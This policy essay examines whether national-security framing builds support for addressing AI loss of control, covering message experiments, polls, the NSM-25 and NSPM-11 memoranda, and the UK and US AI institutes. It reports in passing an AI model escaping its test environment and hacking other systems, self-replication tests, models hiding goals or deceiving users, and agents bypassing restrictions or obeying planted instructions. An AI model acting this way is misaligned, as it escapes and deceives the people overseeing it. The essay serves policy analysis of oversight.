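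Researchers test the effect of a message by comparing people who read it with people who did not. A computer randomly assigns each participant to read one of several texts or to join a control group, which reads a neutral text or nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions. Some measure concern, such as how worried people are about losing control of AI, and others measure support for a policy, such as letting the government halt a dangerous project. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, party and earlier opinions, so any difference in their answers comes from the text or from chance.

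Chance differences between groups shrink as the groups get larger. Suppose 500 people read a message, 500 read a control text, and opinion on a yes-or-no question is about evenly divided. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups is about six percentage points, so a three-point shift in opinion caused by the message would probably go undetected.

In the most relevant experiment of this kind, which is now old, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 Americans and tested three messages about an arms race with China. All participants first read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for purposes such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. The control group read nothing more, while each of the other groups then read a short news article.

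| Message | Main point | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
| Risks of an arms race | The arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely | Elon Musk |
| Common humanity | The arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and people should use AI for the good of all | Stephen Hawking |

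Participants then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages.

Only the article on the risks of an arms race had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the same study. None of the articles measurably raised support for cooperation. Many participants saw no conflict between cooperation and military investment, and 29% of those who wanted to cooperate with China also wanted to invest more in military AI. Persuading people to support cooperation may therefore do little to turn them against an arms race.

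The nationalist article did not make people more enthusiastic about military AI, which might reassure advocates who want to talk about security. But everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had already read about an arms race worth billions, so the article may have had little to add. The common humanity article had no measurable effect, even though it contained the same warning of war as the successful article, which is discouraging for advocates who want to address the whole world. But the two articles quoted different people, so participants may have been reacting to Musk and Hawking. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a later test that avoided this problem by removing speakers' names from quotations before voters read them.

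A bigger limitation is that the three articles dealt with a rival and a war, and none was about AI escaping human control. In survey answers closer to that subject, participants considered cooperation between the United States and China more likely on value alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) than on any of four other issues. They gave it a 48% chance on average, compared with 40% for preventing abusive surveillance.

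Americans also trusted the military with AI more than most other institutions. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results*, the military and university researchers shared the highest score for developing AI in the public interest, at 1.56. Technology companies scored 1.44 and the civilian government 1.16. The public might therefore find a general's warning about loss of control more convincing than a regulator's, though Zhang and Dafoe did not test this.

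### Jobs, children and extinction

Newer message tests cover more of the themes that advocates argue about, but they mostly rank messages rather than measure their effects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 screens of four randomly picked messages and chose the most and least compelling message on each screen. A message scores zero if people choose it as the most compelling as often as they choose it as the least.

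Messages about jobs came first, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Messages about existential risk came last overall and were worst or second worst in most groups, although they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The weapons theme is the closest this test comes to national security framing, but it concerns misuse. Nobody read a message about an AI system escaping and attacking the country. The party difference is still useful to advocates because it fits the common belief that security language appeals to Republicans. But preferring one theme to others doesn't mean supporting a particular policy.

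Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message can distort the theme's result. A mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score, while the other two averaged about zero. Because the test used a forced choice, one theme had to come last even if all six would change people's minds, and there was no control group to show whether any of them did.

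Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organizations that want to mobilize the public on AI, offer three psychological explanations for the result: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger outside their experience. All three are plausible, but Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI.

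They propose campaigning on everyday harms to win general safeguards, such as independent audits and testing before release, that would also help against catastrophes. They admit that the campaign could win age limits for chatbots and go no further. Even if it succeeded, the safeguards would not cover a system that escapes before its release.

Their third explanation may have weakened since the test. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which participants recorded their reactions as they listened. The most effective sequence began with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved to the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with future catastrophes. It worked with men and women, conservatives and liberals.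 The incident may fit in the middle because an escape that has already happened is easier to imagine than a forecast. But participants were not randomly assigned, so the focus groups cannot show whether the order made the sequence effective or whether the incident would have worked as well alone.

A long warning about extinction can change some minds. In March 2026, a public event at Harvard University focused on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

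Among attendees who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered them. There was no control group, and an audience that starts at 50% is hardly typical. If officials respond the same way, though, a briefing may shift the views of a general who is new to AI more than those of staff who already handle AI policy.

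Blaming the companies is another option, and the best evidence for it comes from Britain. *UK Compass* tested several ways of presenting AI regulation to voters. Only reining in the power of technology billionaires appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. A majority of Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative. Like national security framing, this message gives people an opponent, but because that opponent is a company at home instead of a foreign state, it might build support for regulation without feeding rivalry with China. Its effect on concern about loss of control is unknown.

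### How much the words "national security" add

Ordinary opinion polls collect more answers but allow weaker comparisons, because everyone usually answers the same questions, and those questions differ in what they propose as well as in how they describe the danger.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, covers a poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78% and was lowest for testing for national security risks. The table compares support for this testing with support for some other measures in the poll.

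| Measure | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% | 88% | 83% |
| Congress should ensure that the risk of losing control is addressed | 84% | 87% | 82% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Government-led instead of company-led safety standards | 62% | 67% | 61% |
| Federal testing for national security risks | 59% | 56% | 65% |

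Republicans were nine points more favorable than Democrats to national security testing, so the phrase probably has some partisan appeal. But more Republicans supported mandatory safety testing than national security testing, which suggests that advocates don't need security language to win Republican voters.

However, the two questions describe different policies. In its national security question, the AI Policy Institute (2026) asked about government experts working with AI companies to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some respondents may have disliked the government's role, and others may have thought the arrangement too weak. The question also concerns misuse, so the 59% is weak evidence of how people would respond to a warning that AI might escape.

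A closer comparison suggests that the label makes hardly any difference. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 88% of voters want the White House to have AI systems evaluated for national security, and 87% for their effects on children and families. The institute studies family policy, so it had an interest in showing that its own subject was as popular. Still, voters seem to approve of testing AI for almost any serious purpose.

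Voters also support action on loss of control when security isn't mentioned. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84% agreed that the risk is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. That figure may be inflated, because people often agree with statements a pollster puts to them, and this one combines a factual claim with a demand. The institute set a harder test by making respondents choose between policies. Mandatory standards, including safeguards against AI that evades human control, beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. They also beat a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, so most voters who want restraint prefer standards to a ban.

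### When a rival is building the same thing

One risk of national security framing is that people who hear about a danger will think of a competitor. Gallup found in 2025 that 39% of Americans supported American development of autonomous weapons that use AI, while 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked about American development if other countries built such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports that strong support roughly doubled, from 12% to 25%, in the poll of 3,128 adults, conducted between April 25 and May 5. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to expect AI to benefit national security, by 44% to 31%.

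Gallup changed the situation as well as the words, so this 14-point rise is not the effect of a message. A person can, without contradiction, oppose such weapons in general and still want them if an enemy has them. But an advocate who briefs American officials cannot choose which situation the officials have in mind, and many will assume that China is building whatever the advocate describes.

Support for restraint can also increase when the restraint applies to a rival too. In the summer of 2025, CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, gave 1,202 adults a briefing on lethal autonomous weapons with arguments from both sides. Afterward, 74% wanted the United States to work toward a treaty banning the weapons, enforced by an international agency, down from 81% the year before. Support was similar among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%). Together with Gallup's result, this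 suggests that Americans care less about having these weapons than about their country being the only one without them.

Voters seem willing to accept restraint on AI in general, even without a treaty. In the same Gallup poll that asked about autonomous weapons, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, as Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Only 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The tradeoff was worded more bluntly in Change Research's February 2026 poll of 1,741 registered voters, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, and they still chose rules over keeping America's lead. Accepting a slower pace is easier in a survey than it would be for a president who had just learned that China was ahead.

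Officials and the public come closest to agreement on human control of weapons. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 96% of the professionals said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* describes an advocacy group's poll in which 75% of Americans said that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. Khlaaf and Myers West mean this kind of control when they write about losing control. It may be the easiest topic for an advocate to raise first with the military, but it does not cover a system that escapes from a company's own computers.

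There is less evidence on opinion abroad, which matters for any message meant for audiences in Beijing as well as Washington. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about military AI. They did so because, they note, researchers still know little about how people think about it.

### Concern without priority

Concern about AI is widespread, but it seldom affects how people vote. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026. About 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, did not name AI.

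The same gap appears in the evidence that Trippenbach and colleagues collected. In various polls, about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and in their own five-country survey, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs. Although these levels of concern are roughly equal, jobs came first in the message test and existential risk came last. The jobs message is better at getting people to act, but not at making them worried.

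This gap supports one of the better arguments for national security framing. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that officials and organized interests mostly decide what happens when an issue is a low priority for the public, and they conclude that campaigners should make the issue a higher priority. An advocate with less time could just as reasonably conclude that it is more useful to persuade a few dozen well-placed officials than millions of mildly worried voters, who might support restraint but would not punish a politician for ignoring it.

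### What nobody has tested on defense officials

No published experiment appears to have compared these messages among defense officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have surveyed political elites less often than the public or AI experts. Local officials are also a different audience from generals and intelligence analysts. RAND's exercise came closer because officials had to respond to a rogue AI, but all its players faced the same scenario. Results from the public are a poor substitute, because voters do not plan for war and an official who has spent 20 years studying China may react very differently to the word "threat".

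Officials are also hard to recruit in sufficient numbers. If the Institute for Security and Technology had briefed a random half of its 111 respondents, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups would have been about 19 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. Only a very large effect would have been detectable. To have a good chance of detecting a 10-point effect, researchers would need about 390 officials in each group. The war colleges, where hundreds of mid-career officers study each year, could supply enough participants over time.

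Such an experiment would have to ask officers what they want the government to do, as well as how worried they are. Suppose 20% of the control group wanted urgent action on AI, compared with 40% of those who had read a national security message. The message would have worked as its supporters hope if most of the additional officers wanted the government to have the power to halt a dangerous American project, but it would have backfired if most of them wanted to beat China to superintelligence. The message would look equally successful in both cases if the survey measured only concern.

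## What the 2024 national security memorandum gained and what replaced it

Two presidential memoranda offer evidence of what officials do once they accept AI as a national security matter, which experiments can't yet show. Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on October 24, 2024, and Donald Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. Both are presidential orders to federal agencies, and neither needed a vote in Congress. Biden's memorandum called for the government to test for dangerous autonomy. Trump's has better definitions of control, but its strictest demands concern AI vendors.

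### The testing plan of 2024

Executive Order 14110, Biden's broad order on AI from October 2023, called for a separate memorandum on national security, which became NSM-25. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the leading role in testing frontier AI to a civilian body, the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute became the government's main contact for developers who agreed to have their models tested.

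Within 180 days, the institute had to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. The tests would examine whether a model could:

- help with offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carry out malicious behavior autonomously
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such abilities

The institute could add other risks, and would share its findings with the developer, the national security adviser and other agencies.

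The first two abilities matter mostly for misuse, while the last two are also relevant to loss of control, because an escaped system would have to act without human direction, and a model that builds other dangerous models could start the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. The Biden White House also listed "system autonomy" among the risks that the institute should build a lasting ability to assess.

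The list therefore covered autonomous behavior but only some uncontrolled behavior. NSM-25 never mentions loss of control, and it did not require testers to check whether a model deceives its overseers, resists shutdown or copies itself. The word "malicious" also fits misalignment poorly, since the agent that ignored the moved coin had the wrong goal but no malice. Testers could have examined all this under "other risks", but they could also have skipped it and still met the requirement.

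No security agency had to test for autonomy. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests for hacking, the Energy Department would test for nuclear risks, and several agencies would plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks. The institute had to write safety guidance for developers, but that guidance didn't have to cover autonomy either. The part of NSM-25 closest to loss of control thus depended on one civilian institute, and no other agency had orders to take over if the institute lost that role.

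Developers could refuse the institute's tests without penalty. If the institute found that a model could seriously harm the public, it could tell the developer and recommend changes, but it could not delay the release. Testing before public release may also come too late, because a model could escape while the company is still using it privately.

### Safety alongside speed

Testing was a small part of the long memorandum, which was also meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. The Biden White House wanted agencies to attract foreign AI specialists, speed up permits for data centers and power lines, and protect American developers from foreign spies. It also wanted the military and intelligence agencies to buy AI faster, warning that the country otherwise risked "losing ground to strategic competitors." A companion framework limited how agencies could use AI themselves, and the institute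 had no say in whether a system was fit for that use.

Safety advocates welcomed NSM-25 with reservations. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), Hamza Chaudhry praised the stronger role for the AI Safety Institute but warned against a purely competitive approach. Chaudhry also wanted mandatory rules instead of voluntary ones, and asked the government to carry out the memorandum whatever the result of the coming election.

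Trump won that election eight days later. Biden had signed NSM-25 only 88 days before leaving office, so its safety program needed the next president's support to make progress. All but two of the memorandum's dated tasks came due after he left, including testing the two frontier models, due by April 22, 2025, and the institute's first annual report to the president, due that July. The two earlier tasks set up working groups.

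### What Trump ordered instead

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rests on four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** Agencies should remove barriers to AI and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
- **Adaptation:** They should draw on commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and customize or build their own where necessary.
- **Assurance:** They should make sure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no vendor or adversary can disable them.
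- **Accountability:** Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, and agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the change was needed because NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. The text of NSM-25 offers little support for the second criticism, since it called for contracting rules that would help new companies compete.

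Under the third pillar, the Trump White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. These are roughly the opposites of loss of control and misalignment. NSM-25 defined neither term. Trump also told agencies to prioritize research on both, though without a deadline and only as far as their missions require. An advocate can now use the president's own words to raise loss of control at the Pentagon, without mentioning extinction.

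However, these definitions apply to systems that national security agencies adopt. NSPM-11 has no plan for testing companies' models before their public release, and it does not contain the word "safety". Trump addressed it to 15 officials but left out the commerce secretary, whom Biden had included, and it gives no role to CAISI, the institute's successor. Trump kept the civilian testing body but ended the order that had made it the government's main contact for AI developers.

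Trump also ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days and a review every year after that. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*; Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before troops receive it (Wood and Hamilton, 2026, *Winning by the Rules*).

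Much of the debate over the rewrite concerns what counts as an autonomous weapon. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds no agreement on this question. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the definition include the software that selects targets as well as the drone that strikes them. That would bring more military AI under review, but a general-purpose model that escapes from a company's computers would still fall outside a weapons policy.

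A further order requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the four pillars. It also covers subcontractors. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, for example to keep testing a company's models or exchanging threat information with it. The order followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the pillars to become contract requirements, according to its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

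In principle, agencies could use the same order against a company that kept supplying systems the agencies could not control, because such systems would also violate the assurance pillar. But the order penalizes repeated misconduct, so it is a weak defense against an AI escape, which could do serious harm the first time it happened.

### Which deadlines the agencies met

NSPM-11 set 11 dated tasks, four due by September 3, 2026 and seven by October 3. The revision of the weapons directive is the easiest to check because the Pentagon published the current version. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* noted in early September that time was running out. On September 23, Wood and Hamilton were still using the old directive's review process as their main example. No revised directive seems to have appeared by early December, so the Pentagon has probably missed the September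 3 deadline by three months.

There are signs of progress on another task, forming partnerships with willing companies to protect their AI. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA was taking a key role in a new voluntary program for testing models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. NSPM-11 may not be the source of the program, since Trump signed a separate executive order on AI and cybersecurity the same month, according to ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*.

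The other nine tasks include a classified annex, a plan for computing facilities, a training curriculum, and standard methods for testing AI. Agencies could finish most of them without announcing it, so a lack of news does not mean that they left the work undone.

Staffing gives more reason to doubt the assurance pillar. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit for Congress (Government Accountability Office, 2026). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions at that time. Both figures predate NSPM-11, so they show the conditions Trump's order inherited rather than its effects.

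The Government Accountability Office also found that the Pentagon had changed what it meant by "Responsible AI". A January 2026 strategy calls for models free of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. This requirement concerns the vendor's terms, so a model that meets it could still behave unpredictably.

### Control over the system or over the vendor

Control of AI can mean that people are safe from the system, or that the government commands a tool its maker cannot switch off. The two memoranda differ in which kind of control they promote and how strongly.

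| | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI models covered by the main tests | Frontier models before public release | Systems that national security agencies use |
| Who leads the testing | A civilian institute, with security agencies running classified tests | Defense and intelligence agencies |
| How autonomy or control comes in | Tests for autonomous malicious behavior | Systems must be steerable and controllable |
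| What a company risks by not cooperating | No stated penalty | Loss of government contracts |

NSM-25 mainly addressed danger from AI models and their users, and it left the matter to an institute that could only advise. NSPM-11 covers both kinds of control but is most specific about the vendor. Agencies must ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to disable a system that troops depend on. According to the White House's milder summary, no one may disable such a system without prior approval. On the strict reading, a vendor must deliver a system with no remote off switch, whereas the summary would let it keep the switch and use it only with prior approval.

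Either version could slow the response to a dangerous model. Suppose a company discovers that a model it has sold to the military is deceiving its users. The company could stop every copy within minutes if it had a remote switch. Under NSPM-11, it would first have to convince officials, who might be in the middle of an operation that relies on the model. The military could still shut the system down itself, but the decision would then rest with the organization that most wants to keep it running.

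There is also a good argument for removing the vendor's remote access, because others could exploit it. A spy who broke into the vendor's network could use it to disable American systems in wartime, and an AI system that had taken over that network could use it to alter copies of itself on military computers. On a classified network, the vendor may not be able to see what its model is doing anyway. Removing the access may therefore make some kinds of loss of control less likely, provided that the military watches its systems closely. NSPM-11's definition of controllability requires such monitoring, but an oversight office with seven of its ten posts empty lacked the staff to do it.

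The Trump White House also defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance, lost data or leaked data. This definition fits tools that break down better than systems that resist correction, because a model that skillfully pursued the wrong goal might not count as degraded. The published text never uses the term after defining it, so the definition's purpose is unclear.

On balance, NSPM-11 treats control mainly as command over a tool. Its definitions would support a serious program against loss of control within government, but so far only its demands on vendors carry a penalty.

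### Praise and criticism

Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, gives NSPM-11 more credit. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, pairs his essay on the new policy with a separate one by Horowitz. Nguyen sees a government that depends on AI it did not build and cannot easily give up, and that is using its contracts to demand proof that the technology can be trusted. He calls this standard "assured intelligence", by which he means that agencies test a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, and can cut it off as soon as it goes wrong. That would be real protection from the AI itself, though Nguyen adds that the value of any standard depends on the means to verify it.

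Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, because both presidents wanted people in the chain of command to answer for how they use AI. He mainly questions whether this White House will follow its own rules. By contrast, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

Horowitz is largely right about military use, because Biden also wanted faster adoption. Testing has changed more. Nguyen observes that it has moved from a civilian standards body into the national security agencies. But the AI Safety Institute was supposed to find out whether a model might endanger anyone, while a military evaluator mainly needs to know whether a system will do its job.

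Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, also welcomed NSPM-11. Its president, Brad Carson, praised the memorandum's attention to technical talent, secure computing, testing and new guidance on autonomous weapons (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). One measure the group listed, a reserve of AI experts from outside government, could help in a loss-of-control emergency. But Carson's statement does not mention the civilian testing role that disappeared with NSM-25.

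The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, points out in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the framework published with NSM-25 prohibited some uses of AI and required extra checks on others. NSPM-11 has no equivalent, and where it mentions privacy law it refers only to "American citizens", although noncitizens in the United States also have rights.

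EPIC published its criticism four days after Trump signed the order. One of the 90-day tasks was to write a new policy on how agencies govern their use of AI, which may restore some of what EPIC objected to losing. But Trump revoked the old guidance immediately, so agencies could go three months without either. EPIC is concerned with people's rights, and most of its argument would hold even if humans never lost control of an AI system. That concern overlaps with concern about loss of control where a ban on certain uses also limits how many decisions officials can hand over to machines.

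### How long a presidential order lasts

A single sentence in NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and its guidance 589 days after Biden signed it, although his White House had asked agencies for annual reports over at least five years. Both memoranda state that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court, so if officials had ignored the order to test frontier models, a citizen could not have used it to sue them. Both also leave agencies dependent on Congress for money.

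The national security label may have helped the 2024 memorandum last longer. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but the memorandum that came from it stayed formally in force for another 16 months. This is only weak evidence that security measures outlast ordinary regulation, because it is one case and the new administration may simply have been slow to write a replacement. The memorandum also could have remained in force without agencies carrying out its safety tasks.

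NSM-25 did help establish loss of control as a national security concern, but the gain was small and easily reversed. For a time, official policy held that a model's ability to do harm on its own was a national security matter. A president can set such a policy quickly and without Congress, which is useful when AI is advancing fast. Because such policies are also easy to revoke, advocates who win one should start work on a law at once. NSPM-11 can be revoked just as easily, so its definitions of controllability and steerability may not last either.

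Some supporters of NSPM-11 want Congress to act. Nguyen wants the memorandum's main elements written into defense and intelligence legislation, including the assurance rules and money for independent testing, while ARI has asked for stronger AI provisions in the annual defense bill. A law would survive a change of president, but it would also preserve whichever idea of control Congress put into it. If legislators copy only the ban on vendors' off switches, they will preserve the rule that does least about AI systems escaping control.

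## Safety institutes in London and Washington given a security mission

A government can also change what an agency does without a new law by renaming it and rewriting its goals, as Britain and the United States did in 2025 with the bodies that test frontier AI for them. Supporters of the new security missions can argue that the security label protected the two bodies from politicians who might have closed them. Critics can argue that it narrowed their work to misuse and foreign rivals, leaving no official body responsible for loss of control.

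### The new name in Britain

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI under either name). The conference is an annual meeting of defense and foreign policy officials. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve people misusing AI.

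The institute also gained partners. Its criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, which oversees policing. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, would help assess the risks of frontier AI, and the institute would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise.

Ministers dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit. When Britain launched the institute in November 2023, its stated remit ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new focus a significant departure from that mandate. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both statements can be true only if the institute had been doing little work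 on bias and freedom of speech.

The announcement did not mention loss of control either, but Kyle raised it again ten days later. In a statement recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he warned Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee and explained the new name with the list of weapons, cyberattacks and crimes. Loss of control thus remained part of the institute's job, but it was not the reason he gave for the change.

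### What AISI did next

AISI continued to work on loss of control. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, it published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI agent would need to copy itself to new computers without help, such as obtaining computing power and stealing model weights. AISI concluded that the models of the time did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the success rate on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. AISI still thought an attempt at self-replication was unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

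In July 2025 AISI also launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on misalignment, with partners that included Canada's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. In the week of the renaming, the Center for AI Policy had raised the fear that AISI would confine itself to harms with a clear perpetrator. The project is good evidence against that, because misalignment involves no criminal or foreign state.

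The AI Now Institute worried instead that the government was turning to military and intelligence uses of frontier AI, and took the partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign of this. The government had described the partnership as a way to assess risks. The two purposes can overlap, since an army that wants to use a model will also want to know how it fails. The public record does not show how much of the joint work serves each purpose.

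The UK government was slow to promise AISI more money after renaming it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, implies that AISI's budget is about $80 million a year, or roughly £60 million. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would double the annual budget if spread over two years, or raise it by half if spread over four. The same package included £100 million for a laboratory on AI and biological threats.

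The funding increase came 20 months after the renaming but only a few months after the breakouts of summer 2026, so the breakouts are the likelier cause. They may have had more effect because an institute with "security" in its name already existed to receive the money, but one with "safety" in its name would have had an equally good claim.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The American institute originally had a broad task. NIST (2024), the Commerce Department's standards agency, wrote that it existed "to advance the science of AI safety" and address the risks of advanced AI. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

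Much of the American center's mission concerns security, though the word is not in its name. The center was renamed again in the fall of 2026 to include "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's duties as of late November. The center is industry's main contact in the government for testing. It leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons," and coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. It also has to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

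Loss of control is not on the list, and two details of the wording make it harder to add. First, the risks must be demonstrable, which means somebody has already seen them, but the worst escape might have no earlier example. Second, the center is required to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems. An American model that had learned to hide its goals could behave in much the same way, but the mission doesn't include checking for that.

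Much of the center's work concerns rivalry with China. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center in March 2026, including tracking "strategic competition between the U.S. and China" and protecting American AI from adversaries. The other three concerned the adoption and secure use of American AI. In September 2025, the center evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that agents running on the most secure one were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions an attacker had planted. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release that June.

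AISI examined the same two models for a different purpose, to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones at hacking. It found that the two performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Testing Chinese models therefore doesn't in itself show that a body has narrowed its focus to foreign rivals. The size of the gap also matters for loss of control, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been downloaded.

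The American center's newest tests also mostly cover misuse, a focus it either chose or was given. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions, with both harmless and harmful uses, that the center developed with the company Scale AI. The models often answered even when they identified the risk. Scale had asked which area of national security to start with, and the government picked chemistry. In November the center asked for comments on a guide to measuring "uplift", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is a measure of misuse because it is the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows.

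But on October 20, 2026, the center and the NSA released guidance on AI systems that act on their own, jointly with the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and others (NSA, 2026). The guidance covers "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions in the real world that their users did not intend, such as bypassing restrictions, moving sensitive data or breaking into other systems. It recommends ten practices to help organizations prepare for such incidents during training and evaluation, contain them and report them.

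This guidance is the best evidence in either country that security officials can take up the problem as advocates describe it. The National Security Agency, a spy agency, is warning about the AI itself. The guidance also applies while a developer is still training and testing a model, before public release. However, it is voluntary, and its definition is wider than loss of control because it includes cases where people can easily stop the agent. Most of what it covers would fall under "deviation", the mildest of the three degrees that Stix and colleagues proposed.

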